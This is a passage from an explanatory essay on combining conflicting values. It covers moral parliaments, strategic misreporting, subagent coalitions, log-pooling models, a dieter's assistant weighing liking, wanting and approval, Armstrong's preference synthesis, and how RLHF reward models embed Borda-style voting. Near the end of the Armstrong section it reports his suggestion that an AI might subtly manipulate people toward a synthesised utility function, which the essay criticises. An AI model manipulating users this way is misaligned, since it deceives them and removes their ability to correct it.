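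In less tidy cases, we can only guess what the parliament would decide. Newberry and Ord describe Kira, who divides her credence among four views about eating animals and is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. They think her delegates would probably settle on the curry, because none of them strongly objects to it, but they can't derive this without specifying how the delegates bargain.

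A parliament that considers one decision at a time may also do something worse according to every theory. Suppose Rosa has equal credence in three theories and receives three proposals, one after another.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | +1 | +1 | −10 |
| Second proposal | +1 | −10 | +1 |
| Third proposal | −10 | +1 | +1 |
| All three | −8 | −8 | −8 |

Two-thirds of the delegates favour each proposal, so Rosa accepts all three, and the result is 8 units worse on every theory. Delegates who considered the three proposals together would unanimously reject them. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that bundling more decisions prevents more of these mistakes but makes it harder to work out what the parliament would do.

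Other methods have the same problem. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that it affects the Borda count, variance normalisation and even the favourite-theory rule he once defended. Newberry and Ord also cite Nick Beckstead, who showed that every approach to uncertainty about facts is either reckless about tiny chances of enormous gains, too timid, or intransitive. If the same holds for moral uncertainty, any method Rosa uses that avoids fanaticism will be either too timid or intransitive.

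### Threats and lies

Delegates who can bargain can also make threats. Suppose Rosa could give her money to a campaign against vaccination, which scores −100 on A and 0 on B. B's delegates could threaten to vote for it unless A's delegates vote for the sanctuary. If they carried out the threat, A's delegates would expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34, so they would do better to give in and get 0. B's delegates would lose the 4 they expect from an ordinary ballot if they carried it out, but delegates who can bind themselves to deals can presumably bind themselves to threats too. Newberry and Ord would use common sense to decide which options come to a vote. That might exclude the campaign, but it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the options.

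The ten trustees can also influence the decision by misreporting their scores, because only they know what they really think. Suppose each trustee scores every option from 0 to 10 and the foundation adds up the scores. If they are all honest, the clinic gets 60, the beans 90 and the sanctuary 40. But if the six who believe A all report 0 for the beans, the beans' total falls to 36 and the clinic wins.

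Asking for rankings doesn't solve the problem, since the Borda count, as we saw, also rewards dishonest voters. If everyone is honest, the clinic beats the beans by 12 points to 10. The other four trustees can raise the beans to 14 points by pretending to prefer them to the sanctuary. This lie leads to a better compromise, but the six can respond by ranking the beans last, and then the clinic wins again.

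The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows how general the problem is. It covers any rule that picks a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, as long as at least three options can win. Unless the rule has a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins, a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

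Random ballot escapes the theorem because it uses chance. A trustee's vote counts only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome alone, so the trustee has no reason to name anything but a true favourite. But honest voting leads to the clinic or the sanctuary, when everyone could have had 9 from the beans. To get the beans, the trustees must bargain, which again gives them a reason to bluff about what they would accept.

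MacAskill and colleagues give no weight to strategic voting when they choose a voting rule. They point out that a person who understands a theory knows how it ranks the options, so the theory's stated ranking can't differ from its true one. But Rosa can still deceive herself. She might talk herself out of believing B because it would require her to give up meat, and no voting rule can correct a credence she has already distorted.

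It is less clear whether desires can misreport. Suppose Dana often thinks "just five minutes" when she craves her phone, and then spends the evening on it. If that thought has repeatedly led to the phone, she may have learned to think it, although nobody set out to deceive her. The false estimate helps the craving win, as a lie would. Calling it strategic would require evidence that it depends on how she makes decisions. For example, she could start giving the phone a fixed hour every evening, regardless of how long she expects to use it. If her estimates then became accurate, the craving would resemble a voter who stops lying when it no longer helps. If they stayed just as low, ordinary optimism would explain them better.

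### Coalitions of subagents

In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo goes further than most writers in treating motives as strategic. He assumes that an agent's goals can act as subagents that understand their situation and protect their own interests. He admits that this is speculative, and finds it more plausible for broad worldviews than for simple drives. But he also thinks people's inner conflicts are hard to describe without an assumption like this.

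In 2025 Ngo hypothesised that such subagents would bargain over decision procedures, rather than use a weighted sum of their utilities or agree on every outcome in advance. A weighted sum would reward exaggeration, as with Alice and Bob's cakes, and the subagents can't foresee every choice they will face. They might each control one kind of decision, choose at random whose turn it is, or let one divide the benefits and the other pick first. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each subagent does best by following it.

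Ngo also approaches the question from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which a goal is a prediction held so firmly that the agent acts to make it come true. He treats clusters of beliefs and goals within such an agent as subagents. To keep them honest, he would combine their predictions through a betting market, choose between their plans by auction and settle disagreements about values by random ballot, as in Newberry and Ord's parliament.

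Ngo hypothesizes that subagents who bargained over procedures would often end up with something like this combination. Critch's result, in which influence shifts toward the better forecaster, gives the hypothesis some support, because a betting market has the same effect. But Ngo does not prove that the two approaches converge, and he describes the work as vague and tentative.

Critics have objected that such coalitions are unstable, because the subagents could choose a leader at random and turn the coalition into an ordinary utility maximiser. Ngo replies that this would be a bad deal for them. Rosa's case supports him, since a random leader is worth only 6 to one side and 4 to the other, while the beans are worth 9 to both. Ngo accepts that coalitions sometimes collapse, as countries fall into dictatorship, but thinks that countries that avoid this tend to overtake those that don't. The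 comparison with countries is weaker support, because democracies have been common for only a small part of history.

Another objection is that successful bargaining would produce a utility maximiser. If the subagents can use lotteries, any deal that they can't all improve on maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. In Rosa's case, the beans have the highest sum for any weight on A between 0.1 and 0.9, so her choice would fit either account. Ngo answers that the objection assumes ideal bargaining. Subagents that can hide their utilities or break promises need a procedure they can trust, and agreeing to maximise a sum doesn't give them one.

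But even a good procedure is useless if the subagents abandon it whenever they lose. Ngo suggests that self-trust could hold a coalition together, because someone who breaks her past selves' commitments can hardly expect her future selves to keep hers. This idea, which resembles Ainslie's account of self-control, is most plausible for repeated bargains, since a subagent that has lost its only chance of influence has less reason to cooperate.

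### Goals as probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) model coalitions mathematically in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent each agent by a probability distribution over outcomes, which stands for both its predictions and its goals. For example, Rosa might have one motive that favours people and another that favours animals, both of which strongly favour the beans.

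| | Beans | Clinic | Sanctuary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive favouring people | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Motive favouring animals | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Linear pool | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.908 | 0.046 | 0.046 |

The linear pool is the weighted average of the distributions, which is equivalent to a random ballot between the motives. The logarithmic pool raises each probability to the power of its motive's weight, multiplies the results for each outcome and rescales the products to add up to 1. With equal weights, the clinic and the sanctuary each get √(0.07 × 0.03), or about 0.046, and the beans get 0.9. Dividing by their sum, 0.992, gives the last row. This pool makes the outcome that both motives favour more likely than either motive does alone.

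Lee and colleagues measure an agent's welfare from an outcome by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. An agent benefits from joining a pool if its expected welfare is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own:

gain = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

Here P is the pool, Pᵢ is the agent's own distribution, and the sums run over all outcomes o. Each of Rosa's motives has an expected welfare of −0.386 alone, −0.381 in the logarithmic pool and −0.403 in the linear pool. Each gains about 0.006 from the logarithmic pool and loses about 0.017 from the linear one.

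Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never benefit one agent without harming another. An agent's gain equals the entropy of its own distribution (how spread out it is), minus the entropy of the pool, minus a measure of how far the two distributions differ, which is never negative. Because the pool is a weighted average of the agents' distributions, its entropy is at least the weighted average of theirs. The weighted average of the agents' gains therefore can't be positive.

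If there are only two outcomes, two agents with different distributions can't both benefit from a logarithmic pool either. An agent gains only if the pool raises the probability of the outcome that agent considers more likely. The pool's probability for the first outcome lies between the agents' own probabilities. For both agents to gain, the lower of their probabilities would therefore have to be above one half and the higher one below it, which is impossible.

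With three or more outcomes, all the agents can gain, as Rosa's motives do. But some groups are incompatible, because at least one agent loses no matter which positive weights they use.

The logarithmic pool avoids the problem that arose when Dana's sense of duty counted as three motives. If the new motives divide the old one's weight between them and pool back to its distribution, the overall pool stays the same. However, a motive can gain from joining a pool while one of the motive's own parts loses. Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent's distribution can result from pooling any number of different subagents greater than one, so, as with models of multiple selves, an agent's behaviour alone can't show how many subagents it has.

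These results depend on whether log probability measures welfare. Lee and colleagues use it because most modern neural networks, including large language models, learn by maximising the log probability of their training data. Many of these networks also produce their outputs in a way that matches logarithmic pooling. This is a good reason to use log probability to study how such networks combine their components, although they caution that the components in their model need not correspond to identifiable parts of a network. But it doesn't show that anything is better off when log probability rises, because a doctor, for example, can be 90 per cent sure that a patient will die without wanting that outcome.

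The measure also has an odd consequence even when a distribution does represent a goal. Each of Rosa's motives gives the beans a probability of 0.90, but its expected welfare is −0.386 under its own distribution and would reach its maximum, −0.105, if the beans were certain. Each motive would therefore prefer almost any change that made the beans more likely, even though its own distribution is supposed to represent its goal.

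Forecasters have a better reason to use logarithmic scores. A forecaster's predictions don't affect the weather, so she gets the best expected score by reporting her true probabilities. In the pooling model, the agent's probabilities stay fixed while the outcomes become more or less likely, so this justification doesn't apply.

A different measure can turn the gain into a loss. Suppose the motive that favours people values the beans at 10, the clinic at 9 and the sanctuary at 0, the same order as its probabilities. Its expected value is 9.63 under its own distribution but 9.49 under the logarithmic pool, so it would do better to stay out.

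## A dieter's assistant: combining one person's conflicting signals

Rosa knew how much credence she gave each moral theory, whereas a software assistant that plans someone's evenings has to infer what that person wants from what it can observe. Suppose Simon is on a diet and uses such an assistant. It can see from his face that he loves cake and from his orders that he often chooses it, but he has also told it that he ought to go running instead.

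A group of AI safety researchers has proposed treating such signals as evidence of three kinds of preference: liking, wanting and approving. The experiments on rats showed that liking and wanting can occur separately. The proposal gives an example for each of the eight combinations of the three. For instance, people like and approve of many hobbies they can rarely bring themselves to start, and they approve of work they neither like nor want to do.

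Under this proposal, the assistant would estimate Simon's liking from his facial expressions, his body language or a questionnaire. It would estimate his wanting from his choices, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that best explain someone's behaviour. It would measure his approval by asking him to rate each option, then rescale the three measures to make them comparable. Each measure can mislead, since Simon may smile out of politeness, choose cake because there is nothing else in the house, or say what he thinks sounds good.

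### When a system follows choices alone

Many recommender systems rely mostly on engagement, meaning what people click on, watch and share. In 2022 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled how this can go wrong. In their model, a user has an impulsive side, which takes the next item if it is tempting enough, and a reflective side, which weighs the value of the items against other uses of their time.

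Suppose Simon opens an app to watch one cookery video. The first video is worth 5 to him and each further one is worth 1, but each takes time that he values at 2. If he stops after one, he gains 3. If there is a 50 per cent chance after each video that he is tempted to watch another, he watches two on average and gains only 2. If the chance is 80 per cent, he watches five on average and loses 1, so he would do better to delete the app. A company that measured only viewing time would count each increase in that chance as an improvement.

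Smitha Milli and colleagues looked for such a gap on Twitter in February 2023. About 800 users rated posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had picked for them, along with the latest posts from accounts they followed. Among the political posts, 62 per cent of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the latest posts. Hostility to the other political side appeared in 46 per cent of the algorithm's picks and 38 per cent of the latest posts. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they did not prefer its political posts.

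Engagement therefore matched what these users said they wanted fairly well in general, but poorly for political posts. Ranking posts by stated preferences instead would have reduced the angry and hostile content, but it might also have shown people fewer posts from the other political side. Stated preferences can have drawbacks too, so replacing engagement with them would not obviously be an improvement.

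### Rules for combining three scores

Suppose the assistant has scored three ways for Simon to spend the evening, each out of 100.

| | Liking | Wanting | Approving | Sum | Minimum | Squared shortfall | Sum with approval tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 80 | 90 | 10 | 180 | 10 | −8,600 | 200 |
| Running | 30 | 20 | 90 | 140 | 20 | −11,400 | 320 |
| Novel | 60 | 50 | 60 | 170 | 50 | −5,700 | 290 |

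The plain sum picks cake. The minimum picks the novel because its lowest score is 50. The squared-shortfall rule comes from the proposal:

R = −(100 − liking)² − (100 − wanting)² − (100 − approving)²

This method penalises one large shortfall more than several small ones. Cake loses 8,100 points for its low approval alone, so the novel wins. If approval counts three times in the sum, running wins.

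The novel has the highest sum when approval is weighted between 1.2 and 2 times as heavily as each of the other signals. Cake has the highest sum below that range, and running does above it. As with Ana's utilities, whoever sets the signals' scales also sets their weights.

The proposal sets three conditions for a good rule. The first is unanimity, which is the Pareto condition applied to the three signals. The second is a veto, which lets approval, or a list of fixed values, block an option. The third is aversion to inequality, which requires the three scores to stay within a certain range of each other. Not all of the proposal's claims about which rules meet these conditions are correct.

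It claims that a rule that follows wanting alone, or approval alone, satisfies unanimity and has a veto. Both rules satisfy unanimity, but only the rule that follows approval gives approval a veto. An assistant that follows wanting gives Simon cake, even though he rates it at 10 for approval.

According to the proposal, the squared-shortfall rule also satisfies unanimity and aversion to inequality but has no veto. Unanimity holds as long as no score is above 100, since the rule would count a higher score as a shortfall. The rule is averse to inequality only in a weak sense. It ranks the more even of two options with the same sum higher, but it doesn't keep the scores within any range. An option with scores of 100, 100 and 0 gets −10,000, which beats −10,800 for an option with 40 on everything. The same example confirms that approval has no veto.

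Finally, the proposal describes a rule in stages that supposedly meets all three conditions. If an option's lowest score is below a threshold, that is its overall score. Otherwise, its overall score is its approval score if that is below a second, higher threshold, and the average of all three scores if not. With thresholds of 20 and 60, cake scores 10, running 46.7 and the novel 56.7.

But suppose Simon rates a duller novel at 55 for liking, 45 for wanting and 59 for approving, all lower than his ratings for the first novel. Because its approval is just below 60, its overall score is 59, which beats the better novel's 56.7. The rule therefore violates unanimity. Adding 30 points to every average would fix this, since every option in the last stage would then score above 60.

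Even under the repaired rule, a low score for liking or wanting can veto an activity, just as a low score for approval can. If Simon's wanting score for running fell from 20 to 19, running's overall score would be 19, however strongly he approved of it. That seems wrong for someone who uses an assistant partly because he doesn't feel like running.

In the proposal's example, Simon, a dieter, may see a cake and eat it, see it and resist, or never see it. The squared-shortfall rule ranks eating the cake first, and the rule in stages ranks never seeing it first. An assistant that controls what Simon sees can therefore reduce the conflict between his preferences by hiding the cake, without deciding which preference should win.

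The proposal suggests several ways to choose among the rules. The assistant could give more weight to whichever signal it measures most accurately, test a rule where mistakes do little harm, or look for a more complete signal, such as how satisfied Simon is in hindsight. But hindsight has its own distortions, as the cold-water experiment showed. The assistant could also ask Simon how to combine his preferences. His answer would carry some authority, but as a considered statement of what he thinks best, it would itself count as approval. One reader of the proposal wondered whether a system that started only from approval would give too little weight to liking and wanting.

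Another reader asked whether an assistant that notices a strong conflict should stop and tell the user instead of combining the signals. The proposal allows this, because it treats disagreement between signals as a possible sign that a measurement is wrong, and so as a reason to ask. Deciding when to ask may be the best use of the three scores, because it doesn't require a formula that is right in every case.

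### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong has the more ambitious goal of combining all of one person's preferences at a given time into a single utility function. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his research agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI system does most of the inferring but people have to supply the right assumptions and the method for combining the preferences.

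The assistant needs assumptions because it can't infer what someone prefers from behaviour alone. If Simon eats cake every evening, he may want cake and be good at getting it, or he may want to be healthy and be bad at resisting cake. Both explanations fit everything he does, and Armstrong argues that favouring the simpler one doesn't solve the problem.

Armstrong therefore looks for preferences inside a person's own mental models. A partial preference compares situations that differ in only one respect, as when Simon thinks "I'd rather be slim than overweight". Each has a weight that reflects its strength. To discover preferences that Simon isn't currently thinking about, the system would ask him simple hypothetical questions or work out how he would answer them. Long or leading questions could create preferences he didn't already have. Armstrong would also give less weight to answers about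 extreme situations, where people's concepts are less reliable.

The system then groups similar preferences, extends them to cover more situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* contains the formula. Each partial preference sets a target for the gap in utility between two outcomes, and the system chooses the utilities that minimize the squared error from these targets, giving more weight to stronger preferences.

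*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. For cubes, the robot prefers the right bin to the wrong one with a weight of 20, the right bin to the floor with a weight of 12, and the floor to the wrong bin with a weight of 12. These weights are inconsistent, because the two smaller steps add up to 24, not 20. If the floor has a utility of 0, the right bin a and the wrong bin −a, the system minimises

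20(20 − 2a)² + 12(12 − a)² + 12(12 − a)²

The result is a ≈ 10.46, so the whole gap between the bins is about 20.9. The same calculation for eggs, whose three weights are each lower by 3, gives 8.60.

Meta-preferences can change these weights before the system combines them. The robot has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, for treating cubes and eggs alike. It moves each weight one point towards equality, for example from 20 to 19 for cubes and from 17 to 18 for eggs. The values of correct sorting then become about 9.84 and 9.22, which are closer but not equal. Another meta-preference, that only the bins should matter, has a weight of 2, which is enough to eliminate the robot's two weak preferences about objects on the conveyor belt.

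Other meta-preferences are about the synthesis itself. The robot might want preferences to count for less when its answers about them vary. If so, the system blends the standard result with one that penalises such preferences. Armstrong also suggests treating preferences about one's own identity differently, for instance by using a smoothed minimum instead of a sum to combine them.

Simon's meta-preference against being ruled by cravings might halve the weight given to wanting. Cake would then score 135, running 130 and the novel 145. Unlike in Frankfurt's account, a higher-order preference doesn't automatically override lower-order ones, so a vague wish to eat like other people need not outweigh a strong love of cake.

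The resulting function is meant to represent the person as he is. The system corrects factual errors, so if Simon wants to diet only because he falsely believes it will make him popular, the system keeps his preference for being popular and drops his preference for dieting. It doesn't correct his morals, and Armstrong accepts that a bigot's utility function will be bigoted. Armstrong wants a utility function because it is likely to stay stable if an AI system modifies itself, though he grants that human preferences are very far from being one.

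### Objections to the synthesis

An early version of the method, in *toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, spaced the options in each ranking evenly around zero. Suppose Simon ranks four desserts and, separately, three novels. The desserts get −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the novels get −2, 0 and 2, so the best dessert beats the best novel. If we add two novels that are almost identical to the worst one but slightly worse, the five novels get −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the best novel now beats the best dessert. A reader raised this problem in more abstract terms. The Borda count had a similar problem, because irrelevant options changed its result.

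Armstrong answered that preferences about such tiny differences belong in a separate ranking with a very low weight. That solves the example, but someone has to decide which differences are tiny. Another reader noted that if a person has one ranking of good situations and another of terrible ones, the method gives both the same average utility. Armstrong proposed adding a third preference, for the good situations over the terrible ones. He later marked this version as obsolete.

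Readers also questioned the agenda as a whole. One doubted that machine learning could extend a preference for happy experiences to every physical system, when nobody knows which systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that current methods can't do this, and assigned the problem to an earlier step that works out what a person's concepts refer to. Another reader argued that no "actual preferences" exist for the system to check its result against. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he speaks of synthesising preferences rather than learning them.

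*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that the agenda has too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, researchers spent years designing features that people could understand, but large models with few such features worked better. The paper also questions the use of meta-preferences, because people often endorse principles of reasoning that would be disastrous in practice. For example, Simon might say that a rational person ignores pleasure altogether, but it would be a mistake for his assistant to apply that principle.

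Armstrong's general defence is that even a rough synthesis should avoid the worst outcomes. People sometimes find relationships painful, but an AI system that ended all human contact to spare them pain would ignore preferences that almost everyone has. If we can see that, he argues, so can a highly intelligent system. This argument is reassuring about large, obvious mistakes, but it helps Simon's assistant less, because a reasonable person might choose cake, running or a novel.

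He expects many people to reject the result and insist that no machine will tell them what they really prefer. His least convincing suggestion is that, if the function is safe enough, it might be acceptable for the system to subtly manipulate them towards it. A reader replied that people who discovered this would trust the system less, and that it would be better to let them change the function. Simon's objections are also evidence that the synthesis has gone wrong, which the system would lose by talking him out of them.

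### Priorities that apply to a whole week

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the more basic criticism that representing values with a utility function neglects the possibility that they are incommensurable. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) offer a model that keeps a person's values separate for longer. They call these values priorities. Each priority ranks complete decision rules, which determine what a system does in every situation it may face. In their main example, someone deciding how an automated system should handle a runaway trolley wants it to save as many people as possible, spare his family, and avoid harming some groups disproportionately.

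Researchers usually learn such preferences from comparisons in single cases, such as "cake or a run on Monday?". Flanigan and Si argue that these comparisons can miss priorities about the system's overall behaviour. Their proof uses two goods and two people who might receive them, but Simon's diet can have the same structure. Suppose he has two free evenings and two priorities. Variety, meaning one evening of cake and one run, has a weight of 0.9, and a slight preference for cake has a weight of 0.1.

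| Plan for the two evenings | Variety | Pleasure | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cake, one run | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Cake twice | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Two runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the assistant asks Simon about Monday alone, variety favours cake if he will run on Tuesday, and running if he will have cake on Tuesday. If he knows nothing about Tuesday, these considerations cancel out, and he answers "cake" because he likes cake. He gives the same answer about Tuesday. The assistant concludes that he wants cake on both evenings, although that plan scores 0.10 and another available plan scores 0.95.

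Flanigan and Si prove that a priority that cancels out in this way on every question cannot be detected from the answers. As long as the questions concern only single cases, neither more data nor a better learning method would help.

A priority that doesn't cancel out completely can mislead the assistant instead. Suppose Simon wants to run on 60 per cent of evenings and have cake on the other 40, and his dislike of any departure from these shares is proportional to its square. With only two evenings, one of each is the best plan, and two cakes would be further from his target than two runs. So he gains more by choosing a run when the other evening is cake than by choosing cake when the other evening is a run. If he averages over both possibilities, he will answer "run" every time, and the assistant will send him running on both evenings.

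These results assume that Simon gives equal weight to every way the assistant might behave on other evenings. In practice he would probably remember that he had cake yesterday. His answers would then vary from day to day, and an assistant that ignored the reason would treat the variation as noise. Flanigan and Si suggest that this may cause some of the inconsistency in real surveys. They show that egalitarian, proportional and equal-treatment priorities can all cancel out completely, so the problem matters most for systems that distribute benefits or harms among people.

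Asking about whole weeks is the obvious remedy, but the number of possible plans grows quickly. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons only to estimate how much weight each priority gets. They haven't tested this, and someone would have to turn the words into formulas. When Simon says "not too much cake", he could mean a weekly limit, a maximum share of evenings, or never two days in a row.

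### Torn or indifferent

Single comparisons are hard to interpret even when each evening can be judged by itself. Simon may hesitate between two options because little favours either, or because strong considerations favour both. Flanigan and Si call the first state indifference and the second conflict. They distinguish the two by adding up the evidence for each option separately. The person is indifferent if the combined total is small, and in conflict if it is large but the difference between the two sides is small by comparison.

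We can apply this to Simon's original scores by treating liking, wanting and approving as three equally weighted priorities and dividing the scores by 100. We'll count him as indifferent if the total is below 0.25, and in conflict if the difference is less than a quarter of the total.

| Comparison | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Total | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
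| Cake or running | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | conflict |
| Cake or novel | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.03 | conflict |
| Novel or running | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | prefers the novel |

An assistant that used the plain sum would give Simon cake without detecting either conflict. The model can also rank two options when his signals conflict, whereas the pizza committee leaves two options unranked whenever its members disagree. For example, in the model Simon prefers the novel to running, although he approves more of running.

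Some evidence suggests that people experience such conflicts and can express them. Flanigan and Si reanalysed interviews with 20 people who each made three decisions about which of two patients should get a kidney. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight did so on at least two decisions. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in any conversation, so the count may overstate how often people were torn.

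### Forced answers and reported indecision

Flanigan and Si then simulated people who had five priorities with known weights. Each simulated person chose between pairs of candidates for some benefit, and a learning program picked the questions and estimated the weights from the answers. The program assumed that undecided people still answer according to their weights, with some random error, but the simulated people used one of three other methods when they were undecided.

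| How people chose when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| By tossing a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| By their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| By picking whoever was most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are expressed as shares of the difference in utility between the best and worst choices available. On average, forcing people to answer did little harm to the program's later decisions. But it could lead to serious mistakes in particular cases, and the estimated weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. Errors in the weights matter if someone reads them as a description of what the person cares about.

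In a second set of simulations, people could report that they were undecided. After 25 questions, with moderately frequent indecision, the program's average loss was 0.03 per cent when it used the undecided answers and 1.8 per cent when it discarded them. The loss was 1.2 per cent when people had to choose but followed their weights with random error, as the program assumed. Also asking people whether they were in conflict or indifferent made almost no difference to how fast the program learned.

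Reports of indecision help because they set both a lower and an upper limit on the weights. Suppose the assistant doesn't know how much weight Simon gives approval, but knows that he splits the rest equally between liking and wanting. If he picks cake over running, and we ignore random error, approval must have less than 43 per cent of the weight. If he reports a conflict, approval must have between 31 and 56 per cent, a narrower range.

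The simulated people always knew when they were undecided and, apart from some random error, reported it truthfully. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say they are undecided to avoid the effort of thinking. The program also chose its questions to be as informative as possible, and reports of indecision may help less when the questions are random. When indecision was most frequent, forcing people to choose worked better than letting them report indecision, provided that they followed their weights with unbiased errors. This is unlikely for people who can hardly ever decide.

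The simulations measure losses against the weighted sum of a person's priorities, although Flanigan and Si don't claim that people most prefer the option with the highest sum. An assistant that learned Simon's weights perfectly would still have to decide what to do when he is torn between cake and a novel. Flanigan and Si think the difficulty in combining different people's values is finding a fair rule for trade-offs, while for one person it is learning how she wants to make them. The assistant can therefore ask Simon how he wants to make the trade-off, but he may not have decided.

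## Training a language model on many raters: the voting rule inside the reward model

Simon's assistant learned from one person, so it could ask him how to settle a conflict. The company behind a chatbot usually trains one model on the choices of many people, who may want different things from it. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The company uses their choices to train a reward model, a program that scores responses, and then trains the chatbot to write responses that get high scores.

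Suppose Tess shows a chatbot her first short story and asks what it thinks. It could list every fault (response A), mix praise with the main faults (B), or offer only praise (C). When the company tests these responses, 51 per cent of raters rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and 49 per cent rank them B, C, A.

### One score for people who disagree

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores r(A) and r(B) into the probability that a rater prefers A:

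P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50 per cent. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 73 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

The formula makes sense if the raters are trying to judge the same thing and sometimes slip. When 73 per cent pick one translation of a sentence, the others may have missed an error. But Tess's raters disagree about how frank a chatbot should be, and giving each response a single score means settling that disagreement in some way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every training objective of this kind implicitly contains a collective decision rule.

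Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the voting rule is Borda count when there is "hidden context", meaning the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda counts. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn with equal probability, and a model that can give each response any score.

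If a response gets one point for each response a rater ranks below it, A averages 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 points, B gets 0.51 + 0.49 × 2 = 1.49 and C gets 0.49. So B wins, although A beats both B and C by 51 per cent to 49. The fitted scores, about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C, imply the following predictions.

| | Raters who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 51% | 33% |
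| A or C | 51% | 69% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can match all three percentages, but the best fit matches each response's total. A's predicted shares, 33 and 69, add up to 102, as its actual shares do. If a response won more often than predicted, raising its score would improve the fit. A higher score also means more predicted wins against the same alternatives, so the response with the most actual wins gets the highest score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this match between predicted and actual totals to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

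The theorem also applies to conflict within one person. A single rater who favours frankness on 51 days out of 100 and kindness on the other 49 would produce the same data, and so the same scores. Flanigan and Si argue that forced choices can also hide a conflict the rater feels on a single day.

Raters can gain by lying under the Borda count, just as voters can. If the 51 per cent claim to prefer C to B, A wins with 1.02 points, against 1.00 for C and 0.98 for B.

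### From scores to answers

Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving the chatbot too far from its earlier version. In the ideal case, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(k × score), where a larger k means a weaker penalty. Suppose the chatbot originally gave each of the three responses a third of the time. With k = 1, it gives B 58 per cent of the time, A 29 per cent and C 13 per cent. With k = 5, it gives B 97 per cent of the time and A 3 per cent, although A is most raters' favourite.

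Many developers, however, first replace the individual choices with the majority's choice for each pair, because they regard the minority as noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that the scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A now wins, reversing the earlier result.

### The choice of comparisons

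Leaving C out of the test also makes A win, by 51 per cent to 49. The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as it did with May's marriage partners. In an election somebody nominates the candidates, but here they are responses that software has drawn from a language model.

Let q be C's share of the responses drawn. B beats C 100 per cent of the time and A beats C 51 per cent of the time, a difference of 49 points. If a response's comparison with itself counts as a tie, A does one point better than B against either A or B. B therefore gets the higher score if 0.49q is greater than 0.01(1 − q), or q is above 2 per cent. The reward model gives the higher score to A if one response in a hundred offers only praise, but to B if three do.

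Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so such differences can arise by accident. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving each response a weight that reflects how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it. Paraphrases would then share a weight instead of each adding to it. This stops extra copies of C from changing the scores, but somebody has to choose the measure of similarity, which determines how much C counts.

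The same problem affects chatbot rankings. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, ranks them with the Bradley–Terry formula (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, *Distortion of AI Alignment*, 2025). The site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, which could affect the ranking.

### Strength of feeling

Pairwise choices also don't show how strongly raters prefer one option to another. Suppose the first group values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the second group values them at 0, 10 and 5. B then has an average utility of 9.5, against 5.1 for A. But if the first group's values are 10, 2 and 0 and the second group's are 0, 3 and 2, A still averages 5.1 and B only 2.5. The raters make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options by average utility from such choices, even with unlimited data.

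Their example is a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from well-off families. Information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, matters a great deal to a few users and slightly annoys the rest. If including it raises utility by 10 for 20 per cent of users and lowers it by 1 for the others, average utility rises by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80 per cent of users would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

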